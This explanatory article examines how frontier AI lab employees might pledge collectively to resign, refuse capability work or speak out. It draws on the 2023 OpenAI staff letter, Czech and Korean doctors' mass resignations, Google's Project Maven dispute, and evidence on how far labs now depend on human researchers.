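# What AI Lab Employees Could Pledge to Do Together: Quit, Refuse Specific Work or Speak Out

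## The conditional pledge and the three actions it could call for

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples in the West, and Alibaba and DeepSeek do comparable work in China. Researchers look for ways to make the next model stronger, engineers build and run the computing systems that train it, and smaller teams test models for dangerous behaviour or study how to make them safe. Capability work is work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

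Some lab employees believe capability work could end in catastrophe. Several writers have proposed that such employees sign a *conditional pledge*, a promise to take a stated action only if a stated condition is met. Signatories might promise to resign together, to refuse capability work while keeping their jobs, or to make their concerns public at the same time.

The force of any such pledge depends on how much the labs need the employees who sign it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that the best researchers are in extremely short supply and that pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI staff told her that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. This leverage may not last. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, argued in May 2026 that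 the labs are trying to automate AI research itself, and that a lab that succeeds can replace its most expensive workers with computer chips. If a pledge takes years to gather enough signatures, the signers could lose their leverage before it takes effect.

One person acting alone has much less leverage. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a long public post that accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two senior researchers still working at Anthropic, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had written. The day after the post, OpenAI told reporters that it had recently begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Coxon got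 attention and an unusual degree of open agreement from colleagues, but when one person leaves, the lab loses only that person's labour, and other people can take over the work.

The labs face the same problem with one another. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but believe that no rival would act as responsibly as they would, which gives them a reason to stay and keep building. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the dilemma as one in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat.

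By late July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees had said much the same in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped shape the petition's wording. The petition did not commit its signatories to do anything if the government declined, whereas people who sign a conditional pledge promise to act themselves.

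### From signature to action

An employee who signs a conditional pledge becomes a *signatory* but has to act only if the *trigger* occurs. The trigger is either an event or the pledge reaching a certain number of signatures.

Suppose each of ten researchers at a lab estimates that stopping capability work would leave them worse off by 3, in whatever units they use to weigh pay and career against everything else. Suppose also that a real slowdown requires at least six of them to stop, and that each of the ten would value it at 5 whether or not they took part. A researcher who stops alone ends up at −3. Under a pledge with a threshold of six, nobody has to stop when only five have signed, so nobody has lost anything. The sixth signature triggers the pledge, six people stop, and each of them ends up at 5 − 3 = 2.

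So the pledge removes the fear of acting alone, but researchers may still be tempted to leave the action to others, since a seventh researcher who has watched six colleagues sign gets 5 by staying out and only 2 by joining. The example also assumes that signing does researchers no harm before the trigger, which is true only while the employer does not know who has signed.

When the trigger is an event, such as a lab abandoning a safety commitment, the pledge can take effect with very few signers. If only two people have signed by then, both have to act, and they are nearly as exposed as Coxon was. A pledge can prevent this by requiring both the event and a minimum number of signatures before anyone has to act.

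### Three proposals

The proposal closest to the worked example is *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI risk. Each signatory would promise to "walk away from" their "work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign. The post leaves N and K open and suggests first surveying lab staff to learn whether they would accept any version of the pledge. The pledge is modeled on the moratorium on mirror life, in which synthetic biologists voluntarily halted a line of research they had pioneered because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

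Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work. A website would publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab, and would release the signatories' names only if the pledge triggered. The post illustrates the count with 27, 98 and 125 signatures at three labs. If those were the only labs, the pledge would trigger at N = 25 but not at N = 30, because the lab with 27 signatures would be three short, even though 250 people had signed in total.

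Requiring every lab to take part addresses the fear that a rival would win the race, but it also lets the least willing workforce block the pledge. The post's provisional list has seven labs, two of them Chinese, and its author concedes that researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing a job. Leaving out labs that trail the leader would limit how long the others could pause. One commenter estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need staff at xAI to join.

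The author argues that a public count would have more influence than an open letter, even if the pledge never took effect, because it would show how many people were ready to make a sacrifice. That seems right. The author also argues that a pledge that attracted few signatures would help the case for government action by showing that the industry cannot regulate itself. This is more doubtful, since a lab's management could cite the same low count as proof that its staff are content.

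The words "walk away from my work" pose a bigger difficulty. The post allows a signatory to satisfy them by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by turning up and refusing everything except safety projects. A researcher on approved leave has the employer's consent and breaks no rule. One who walks out without permission has stopped work altogether, which US labour law treats differently from refusing some duties while drawing full pay. Leave and walkouts also deprive the lab of all the signatory's work, whereas someone who refuses all but safety work may leave it with more safety research than before. An employee who already works only on safety could choose that last option without changing anything. Counting all these people together would overstate what they had agreed to do.

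Another LessWrong post proposes a union-like agreement among AI company employees. An earlier post on a related forum, *Unions for AI safety?*, had suggested that an AI workers' union could coordinate slowdowns or strikes across several companies at once. The LessWrong author likes the principle but doubts that US law would let a union bargain over business strategy, and notes that supervisors generally cannot join one. Under the proposal, employees would instead all sign the same public agreement to resign if their company crossed stated red lines. A third party could keep the names confidential and tell the employer only how many people had signed.

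Unlike the walk-away pledge, this agreement takes effect when a specified event occurs, and the signatories leave for good instead of for K months. Its weak point is the choice of red lines. They have to be serious enough that an employer believes people would give up *unvested equity* (shares an employee forfeits by leaving before a set date) over them. But if they are too serious, the lab may cross them only when resigning no longer helps. The author also expects a hostile employer to look for loopholes and keep strengthening its models without technically crossing any line.

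An older forum suggestion would use money to overcome people's reluctance to sign. It borrows the *dominant assurance contract*, a way of funding public goods in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. In the standard illustration, a project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Each is asked to pledge $80, and if anyone holds out, those who pledged get their money back plus $5. Each person does better by pledging, whatever they expect the others to do. They gain $5 if the project fails and $20 (the $100 benefit minus the $80 pledge) if everyone pledges, whereas holding out stops the project and gains them nothing.

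The suggestion for AI was that engineers at particular labs would sign a contract to quit if at least 90% of the engineers at each of those labs had signed by the end of 2024. If too few signed, every signatory would receive $500. Unlike the ten-person version, this one lets up to a tenth of the engineers benefit without signing. The bonus also attracts people who are sure the contract will fail and have no intention of quitting, so the number of signatures would be little evidence of anyone's resolve. The bonuses could also be expensive. At a lab with 1,000 engineers, an organiser who collected 899 signatures would owe $449,500.

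Replies to the suggestion raised a problem that a bonus would not solve. Engineers at each lab tend to think their own employer is more responsible than its competitors, so they think it would be wrong to leave the field to the other labs.

There are no known reports of anyone launching a pledge of this kind at an AI lab, or of one reaching its trigger. The nearest precedent is the letter of November 2023 in which most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned before they had to carry out the threat. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) describes a September 2026 strike vote by guards at the California offices of several technology companies. That vote is a weaker parallel because the guards work for contractors and the dispute was over unfair labour practices.

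### What counts as each action

*Mass resignation* means that many employees give notice at the same time for a shared reason. A sabbatical of any length doesn't count, because the employee keeps the job. Fortune (2024) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had gone on leave until the end of that year while other founders left for good. Brockman was president again in 2026. If hundreds of researchers applied for leave on the same day, they would put pressure on a lab, but the lab could reject their applications.

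*Refusal of specific work* means staying employed while declining named projects or kinds of task. Staff at Google DeepMind have discussed a version they call a research strike. In a full strike, employees stop all work but keep their jobs, so it is neither resignation nor refusal of specific work. The lab gets no work from the strikers, as if they had resigned, but they expect to come back. A pledge to refuse specific work has to separate the tasks signatories will do from those they won't, which can be hard. For example, research into how a model's internal workings produce its answers can make the model safer, but can also help the lab build a stronger one.

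*Joint disclosure* means that several employees make their concerns public at the same time, whether or not they reveal confidential information. "Pacing the Frontier" was a joint disclosure by this definition, though not a conditional one. A pledge should specify whether it asks signatories to reveal confidential information or only to state their own opinions, because their legal position depends heavily on which they do.

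Resigning with a public letter combines quitting with speaking out, though how much the letter discloses varies. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two cases from the same week in February. Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a newspaper essay that set out her objections to its advertising plans. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril but disclosed very little, giving no specific reason for leaving. A pledge can also combine actions deliberately or call for them in sequence.

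### Five yardsticks

*Personal cost* is what signatories lose by acting even if the employer doesn't retaliate, such as salary, unvested equity, a work visa or a reputation among future employers. *Legal risk* is the possibility that others can lawfully dismiss them, sue them for breach of contract or, in the worst case, prosecute them. An action can be high in one and low in the other. Giving notice is usually lawful but may cost a researcher millions of dollars. Publishing an internal document can lead to a court case, even though it involves no immediate loss.

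*Reversibility* is whether the signatories and the lab can return to where they were. People who refuse a project can resume it the next day. People who resign can return only if the lab rehires them, and they no longer have any labour to withhold. People who speak out by publishing a secret cannot make it secret again.

The *effect on the lab* can come from lost labour, which slows capability work directly, or from pressure by customers, investors, governments and remaining staff, which may change the leaders' decisions. A pledge aimed at delaying one training run needs the few dozen people the run depends on, while one aimed at getting a law passed may do better with a thousand signatories from every department.

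*Protection from numbers* is how much each person's risk of retaliation falls as more people join in. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or shares, lawsuits and blacklisting in response to what an employee did or said. A lab can replace three people far more easily than three hundred. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Curi reports that they were accused of mishandling sensitive information. The three dispute the company's account, and Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that the way OpenAI handled the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Acting in a large group protects employees less against a lawsuit over a leaked document, because the lab can sue one person however many others took part.

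## Quitting together and its effect on the lab

If researchers threaten to quit, a lab can keep them by meeting their demands. Once they have quit, meeting those demands helps the lab only if they are willing to come back. A pledge to resign therefore puts the most pressure on a lab before anyone resigns, and the people who sign it hope they won't have to carry it out.

A threat to quit together works only if executives believe that the signatories would leave and that losing them would hurt the lab more than meeting their demand. Executives must also believe that conceding would end the dispute. If half the signatories would leave anyway, or would return with a new demand next month, the lab gains little by conceding.

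Employees who quit have no more labour to withhold. They also lose access to the code, internal discussions and unreleased models, so they can't tell whether the lab has kept a promise or started something worse, and their knowledge goes out of date within months. They can still speak as former employees, as Coxon did. Their departure may also persuade management to take the next threat seriously, but only the colleagues who stayed can make that threat.

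All this makes the promise hard to keep. If the trigger occurs and the lab refuses to budge, each signatory can see that leaving probably won't reverse the decision. The main remaining reasons to quit are that they gave their word and that nobody will believe the next threat if they break it. Managers can foresee this too, so they will take the threat less seriously.

### Putting numbers on the loss

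Suppose a lab has 1,000 people doing capability work and 100 of them resign. The lab needs six months to find replacements and bring them up to speed, and until then the remaining staff cover half of the missing work. The lab loses

100 people × 6 months × ½ = 300 researcher-months.

The lab would lose 300 of the 12,000 researcher-months it would otherwise get in a year. That is 2.5%, about the same as sending everyone home for nine days. It would be a nuisance, but a determined management could put up with it.

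The loss grows faster than the number of people who quit, because each person is harder to replace when many leave at once. If 500 people leave, the other 500 might cover only a tenth of the missing work, and finding that many qualified replacements might take a year. The lab would then lose 500 × 12 × 0.9 = 5,400 researcher-months. That is 18 times the loss when 100 people leave, and nearly half a year's work for the whole lab.

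A few people can do similar damage if everyone else depends on them. For example, four engineers might be the only ones able to keep a large training run going. If they quit and replacing them takes three months, 400 colleagues who need the results might get half as much done in that time. The lab would lose 12 researcher-months of the engineers' own work and 400 × 3 × ½ = 600 researcher-months of their colleagues' work, twice as much as it lost from the hundred resignations.

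Management also has to judge how likely the walkout is. Suppose the signatories want a delay that would lose the lab the equivalent of 100 researcher-months. If a walkout would lose it 300, the lab does better to agree when it thinks the chance of a walkout is above one in three. That threshold falls to about one in six with the four engineers and about one in fifty with 500 leavers. A very large group can therefore get its way even if most managers think it is bluffing.

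With the same numbers, the pressure on the lab fades after people leave. If all hundred would return as soon as the lab conceded, conceding on the first day would save 300 researcher-months. After four months it would save only 100, which is as much as the lab loses by conceding, and from then on the lab would do better to wait for its new hires. If none of them would ever return, conceding would save nothing, even on the first day.

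The example leaves out investors and customers, whose reaction may hurt a lab far more than the missing work. It also assumes the lab does nothing to prepare. A lab that hears of a pledge months ahead can train people to take over from the four engineers. If the handover takes two weeks instead of three months, the loss drops from 612 researcher-months to about 100. A small group in a critical position therefore has good reason to keep its plans quiet until it is ready to act. A group of 500 risks little by announcing its plans early, because no lab keeps 500 spare researchers.

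### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

The one large resignation threat at a frontier lab succeeded in under two days. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman quit that evening, and three senior researchers left with him.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, quickly prepared to take in the rest of the staff. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by Saturday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that the staff could join. According to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, the company would also have taken on the OpenAI shares of anyone who joined, at a cost that one of OpenAI's founders estimated at about $25 billion.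 Talks over Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.

The staff letter came out on Monday. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes the signatories telling the directors that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. They added that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* has a fuller text of the letter, in which the signatories said they would leave "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman were reinstated.

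The letter was much looser than the pledges people have since proposed for AI safety, because "may choose to resign" binds nobody and "imminently" sets no date. But more than 500 people had signed it by Monday morning, and 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That 97% included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman.

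The board held out at first. The Irish Times reported that the directors were prepared to test whether staff would quit. Meanwhile, investors were looking into legal action, rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and customers were contacting Anthropic and Cohere. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. The staff didn't get everything they had asked for. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not return to the board, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal.

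Several people involved explained their decisions under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the threat of a mass exit much more credible, as Luciano-Adams reports. Nadella said he had feared that the staff would leave en masse, which would have been very bad for both companies. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). This testimony is good evidence that the fear of losing the staff mattered, but it can't show that the letter would have been enough without Microsoft and the investors pushing for the same result.

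The case is weak evidence for a safety pledge, partly because the jobs at Microsoft meant people could sign without facing unemployment. Other companies wanted to hire them too. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described Nadella and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, as leading the pursuit, and Benioff publicly offered to match researchers' salaries. Someone who resigns to slow AI down can't very well take a job speeding it up somewhere else.

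Staff also stood to lose money if Altman stayed away. The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* describes a plan for investors to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders at a company valuation of $86 billion. While Altman was out, Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the deal was "as good as dead" without him, and that she had heard a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. The sale was back on track once he returned. Signing the letter thus helped employees protect their shares, while a pledge to quit over safety would require them to give shares up.

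Some signatories were never keen to leave. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* cites Business Insider interviews in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another person said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Wccftech, drawing on the same interviews, adds that some had felt pressure to sign. The worked example also suggests that a bluff can work, but nobody learned how many of the 747 signatories would have left.

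The demand was also unusually easy to meet. A handful of directors could reverse one recent decision in an evening, and everyone would know by morning whether they had. The executives were on the employees' side, whereas in a dispute over safety the employees would probably be threatening the executives. The employees might also demand that a project stop for months, which would be expensive and hard for anyone outside the project to check.

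The letter is an ironic model for safety campaigners. Staff showed that they could overrule the people in charge of the company, but they used that power to remove three directors concerned with the long-term safety of AI, who lost their seats in the settlement.

### Two mass resignations of doctors

Hospital doctors have tried the same tactic in larger numbers. In 2010 a Czech doctors' union launched a campaign called "Thank you, we're leaving", which asked for salaries of 1.5 to 3 times the national average wage. By the end of December, about 3,800 of the country's roughly 16,000 hospital doctors had given notice, effective 1 March 2011. The threat to leave was credible because hospitals in Germany and Austria were short of doctors and paid much better.

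The Czech government at first refused and drew up emergency plans. In mid-February, with about two weeks to go, it agreed to raise doctors' monthly pay by 5,000 to 8,000 crowns, and nearly all of them withdrew their notice. They had won much of what they wanted while still working their normal shifts. Union leaders later complained that the government had not kept all of its promises, but by then the union would have had to organise a new campaign.

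In February 2024 the South Korean government announced that it would raise annual medical school admissions by 2,000, from 3,058. Trainee doctors objected that the plan would do nothing for the specialties and regions short of staff, while critics accused them of protecting their future incomes. By mid-March about 12,000 of the country's 13,000 trainees had walked out, most after submitting resignations. Trainees made up between 30% and 40% of the doctors at the big university hospitals, which cancelled operations and turned patients away.

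The government told hospitals not to accept the resignations, ordered the trainees back to work and threatened to suspend their licences. It sent in military doctors and allowed nurses to take over some of the trainees' tasks. Senior doctors, most of whom stayed, covered much of the rest. In June the government dropped the orders and let hospitals process the resignations. It went ahead with a smaller increase for 2025, of about 1,500 places. It did not return the 2026 intake to 3,058 until April 2025, fourteen months after the walkout began.

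By then President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the expansion, had lost office for declaring martial law, so the outcome can't be credited to the walkout alone. Most of the trainees went back in September 2025, having lost a year and a half of training. That month, trainee numbers reached about three-quarters of their earlier level.

These two cases suggest that threatening to quit together works better than quitting. A quarter of Czech hospital doctors threatened to leave and won a settlement in two months, while more than nine-tenths of Korean trainees quit and needed over a year. Two cases can't prove the point, particularly as granting a pay rise is much easier than reversing a president's flagship policy. The Korean case does show that a determined enough employer can manage without almost an entire grade of staff if the people above and below them fill in.

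The Czech doctors' long notice period is worth copying because it gave both sides two months to negotiate while the hospitals ran normally. But an AI lab worried about its secrets might lock researchers out on the day they give notice, before talks could begin. To get the same time to negotiate, signatories could announce that they will give notice on a stated date unless the lab meets their condition.

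Hospitals also face pressure that labs don't, because patients suffer within days when doctors leave, and voters blame the government. Stopping a training run doesn't deprive anyone of treatment, and it might please some of the public. A lab would mostly lose time against its rivals. In the worked example, the departure of 100 people sets the lab back by the equivalent of nine days, which a leading lab could easily absorb. The departure of 500 sets it back by more than five months, enough to eliminate the two-to-five-month lead that the LessWrong commenter estimated.

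The doctors and the OpenAI staff were also alike in defending, at least partly, their own pay or prospects. None of these cases involved thousands of people giving up good jobs for the benefit of strangers, which is closer to what a safety pledge would need.

### Would the leavers strengthen rival labs?

Employees who fear that quitting would leave the field to worse companies may also end up working for one of those companies. Fortune (2023) raised the possibility that OpenAI's best staff would follow Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic. The Amodeis' departure increased the number of companies racing to build powerful AI.

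Microsoft's offer would have had a similar result. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella testified he wanted to keep the staff from starting their own company or being recruited by others. Their move to Microsoft would have been a disaster for OpenAI, but it would have disrupted AI development for only a few months, because the same people would have resumed the same kind of work under another owner.

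A pledge can deal with this by making signatories promise to stay out of capability work everywhere for a set period, as the walk-away pledge does in effect. But that promise makes a threat to quit less believable. The OpenAI threat was believable because everyone had a well-paid job to go to, and most employers who would pay as much are other frontier labs, which the promise rules out. Safety organisations, universities and government institutes could take some of the leavers, and a funder might guarantee them an income for a year, but finding places for several hundred people at once would be far harder.

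The other answer is the walk-away pledge's rule that enough people must sign at every lab. Under that rule, one reluctant workforce could block everything, so a pledge to resign might reasonably require enough signatures only at the three or four leading labs, even though this leaves some risk from the labs behind them.

People who leave one lab for a rival still hurt the lab they left. If they want to punish a company for breaking a specific commitment, and its competitors have kept theirs, moving to a competitor may even help, since it shows every lab that labs lose talent when they break commitments. But moving to a competitor undermines an effort to slow the whole field.

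### Would the most safety-minded people leave first?

The people most willing to resign over safety are probably those who worry about it most, and many of them already work on it. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, with 100 working on safety and 900 on capabilities, and 200 people resign, 60 of them from the safety teams. The lab loses about 16% of its capability staff and 60% of its safety staff. Capability work slows for a while, but the share of staff working on safety falls from 10% to 5%, and management hears fewer objections.

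Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024, though without a pledge. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team, which researched how to control future AI systems, resigned in May. OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said that only about 16 of some 30 staff who had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained by August. Those who left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders.

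Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". They made no joint demand, so OpenAI never had to choose between granting one and losing fourteen people at once. The company created a safety committee and put Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, on its board. It also told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record. Some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work. The episode shows that gradual departures create little pressure, but it doesn't show what a joint threat from all thirty would have achieved.

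A joint threat to quit from safety staff alone would probably have been weak, because a lab can train its next model without most of them. It would still have had some force because, as Goldman points out, researchers concerned with future systems developed some of the most effective ways to keep today's chatbots from giving dangerous or offensive answers, and a company needs those to sell its products.

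Kokotajlo thought that staying had stopped achieving much. He said that people who wanted to publish research about the risks faced growing pressure, and that those who thought mainly about long-term safety were being sidelined. He regretted not leaving sooner. If he was right, these departures changed the lab's decisions less than the number of people who left suggests. Still, even an employee with no influence over strategy can find a fault in a model before its release, which an outsider usually can't do.

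The simplest protection is to count only capability staff towards the threshold. In the example, a pledge that required 300 capability signatures would not have triggered with 140, and all 60 safety staff would still be at work. The pledge could also excuse safety staff from leaving so that their useful work continues. But it may be awkward to ask other colleagues to give up their jobs for a cause when safety staff, who are most closely associated with it, keep theirs.

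### How far labs still depend on human researchers

All of this assumes that losing employees would hurt a lab. AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments at the leading labs, so employees may already have begun to lose leverage, as Lovely predicted they would.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It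 guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Taken at face value, those figures mean that without AI's help, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice. AI would then account for around 40% of its present speed. However, METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" and that such contributions might come soon.

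Tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggest where people are still needed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which frontier models had to invent a new training method without having seen a recent one devised by humans. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks taken from its work.

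The invention test compared the models' work with a single human method, and the models worked without human help. After a walkout, a lab would still have some researchers to direct its models, so it would do better than those results suggest, but worse than a fully staffed lab, especially at choosing what to try next.

AI assistance can increase or reduce the amount of work a lab loses when researchers quit. In the example of the 100 leavers, if AI lets the remaining staff cover three-quarters of the missing work instead of half, the loss falls from 300 researcher-months to 150. But if AI has also made each researcher twice as productive, each missing month represents twice as much work, and the loss is back to the equivalent of 300. Staff keep their leverage as long as AI mainly multiplies what researchers get done. When AI can do the whole job, the remaining staff and their models can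 cover all the missing work, and the loss falls to zero.

The number of employees with the most leverage is probably shrinking. Labs can do without someone whose work consists of well-specified coding tasks more easily than they could a year ago, but people who choose research directions or rescue failing training runs are no easier to do without. A pledge signed by 50 of them may worry a lab more than one signed by 300 others, which is another reason not to judge a pledge by its number of signatures.

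How long this will last is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' AI research abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

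Outsiders will struggle to tell how much time is left. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The lab's own researchers see much more of that evidence than any outside organiser, and can better judge how much their leaving would hurt the lab.

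## Refusing particular work while staying employed

Unlike people who quit, employees who refuse particular work keep their salaries and can refuse again next month, and managers can end the refusal at any time by conceding. But refusing usually hurts the lab less than quitting, because the lab keeps the rest of each person's work and can often give the refused work to someone else.

### How refusing work slows a project

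Signatories must first name the work they will refuse. They might name a project (the training run for the next model), a customer (the military) or a kind of task (designing the exercises that teach a model to write code). A narrow description leaves little room for dispute about what it covers, but managers can evade it by splitting up the project or moving it to another team. A broad description is harder to evade, but it also covers work nobody objects to.

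Refusing work matters only if the lab has asked you to do it, or might ask. If a salesperson promises not to train models, neither the salesperson nor the lab loses anything.

When engineers refuse a task, their manager will usually look for a willing colleague. If nobody suitable is free, the lab can hire someone, pay a contractor or use AI models for more of the task. It can also order the engineers to do the work, since US labour law gives little protection to people who refuse some duties while drawing full pay. The engineers who refused also need other work. If they move to another capability project and engineers from that project replace them, the two groups have only swapped projects.

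The project slows only if finding and preparing replacements takes longer than the project can wait. Suppose a lab has two projects with six specialists each, and all twelve refuse to continue. Each project needs at least four specialists and can go two weeks without them before everyone else's work stops.

On the first project, the specialists keep thousands of chips working together during a long training run. Only eight people at the lab know how to do this. The two who haven't refused are too few, and the lab needs five months to find and train two more, so the project stops for about four and a half months. On the second project, the specialists check training data, which 200 people at the lab could do. The manager brings in six of them, who take three weeks to learn the details, and the project finishes one week late.

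The number of refusals needed to stop a project is

people who could do the work − the fewest the project needs + 1.

For the first project that is 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 people, and for the second it is 200 − 4 + 1 = 197. If 150 of the 200 refused, the manager would still have 50 to choose from. Organisers therefore need to know how many people could step in. Signatories should also promise not to take over work that a colleague has refused, because otherwise one signatory could replace another.

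### Separating capability work from safety work

A pledge to refuse all capability work has to define the term, unlike a pledge to refuse one named training run. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, shows how hard capability work is to define. Interpretability researchers hope to detect when a model is lying or pursuing a goal its developers never intended, even if its answers look fine.

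Their findings have also helped engineers build stronger models. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year a group led from Stanford used tests based on induction heads to find what a competing type of model lacked, and designed a better version. Researchers concerned about safety also did much of the early work on training models with human ratings of their answers, a method that then helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

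Signatories could decide which tasks to refuse by where the results are meant to be used. An interpretability researcher, for example, could go on examining finished models for hidden goals but decline to join the team training the next model or to develop methods for that team. This would be more practical than refusing tasks whose purpose is to make a model more powerful, because managers can describe almost any project as safety research, and may sincerely believe it. Other people can also check which team someone has joined, which they can't do with a motive. Some findings would still reach the training team, because colleagues talk and read one another's papers.

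A product launch can also depend on safety work. If a lab won't release a model until its testers approve it, a dozen testers can delay the release by withholding approval, even though none of them does capability work. This works only if the lab follows its own rules. If management overrides the testers, the public gets a less-tested model.

Some cases will be unclear however carefully the pledge is written. The organisers could ask a trusted person to rule on these, but that person would need to know about confidential projects. A short list of named projects that signatories agree on beforehand would cover less work but cause fewer arguments.

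### Google and Project Maven

During a dispute at Google in early 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, nine engineers in the company's cloud division refused to build an "air gap". This feature keeps a customer's data on machines physically separate from everyone else's. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), it would have helped Google win sensitive military work, including parts of a Pentagon cloud computing contract called JEDI, potentially worth $10 billion or more.

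Accounts of the immediate result differ. One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers' objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Either way, the engineers achieved more than the worked example would predict for a feature that was not especially difficult and that Google could easily have found other people to build. But the nine were influential, and current and former employees credited them with setting off the much larger protests that followed.

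Most staff outside the cloud division had learned about the Maven contract only in February, five months after Google signed it. More than 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the full-time workforce, signed a petition against it, and some resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract expire. It also published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms.

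That October Google withdrew from the JEDI competition. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The missing air gap may have contributed, but Google trailed Amazon and Microsoft in certification before the nine engineers refused.

Google gave up little revenue by dropping Maven. The head of its cloud division told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, while later reports said Google expected $15 million at first and as much as $250 million eventually. Even the highest figure was less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company. A lab that stopped training its next model would give up far more, so Maven is weak evidence about whether staff could win that concession.

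After staff kept Google out of Maven, the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that US forces have since used Maven to select targets in the war with Iran. Similarly, if researchers at one AI lab refused to train a model, a rival might train a similar one.

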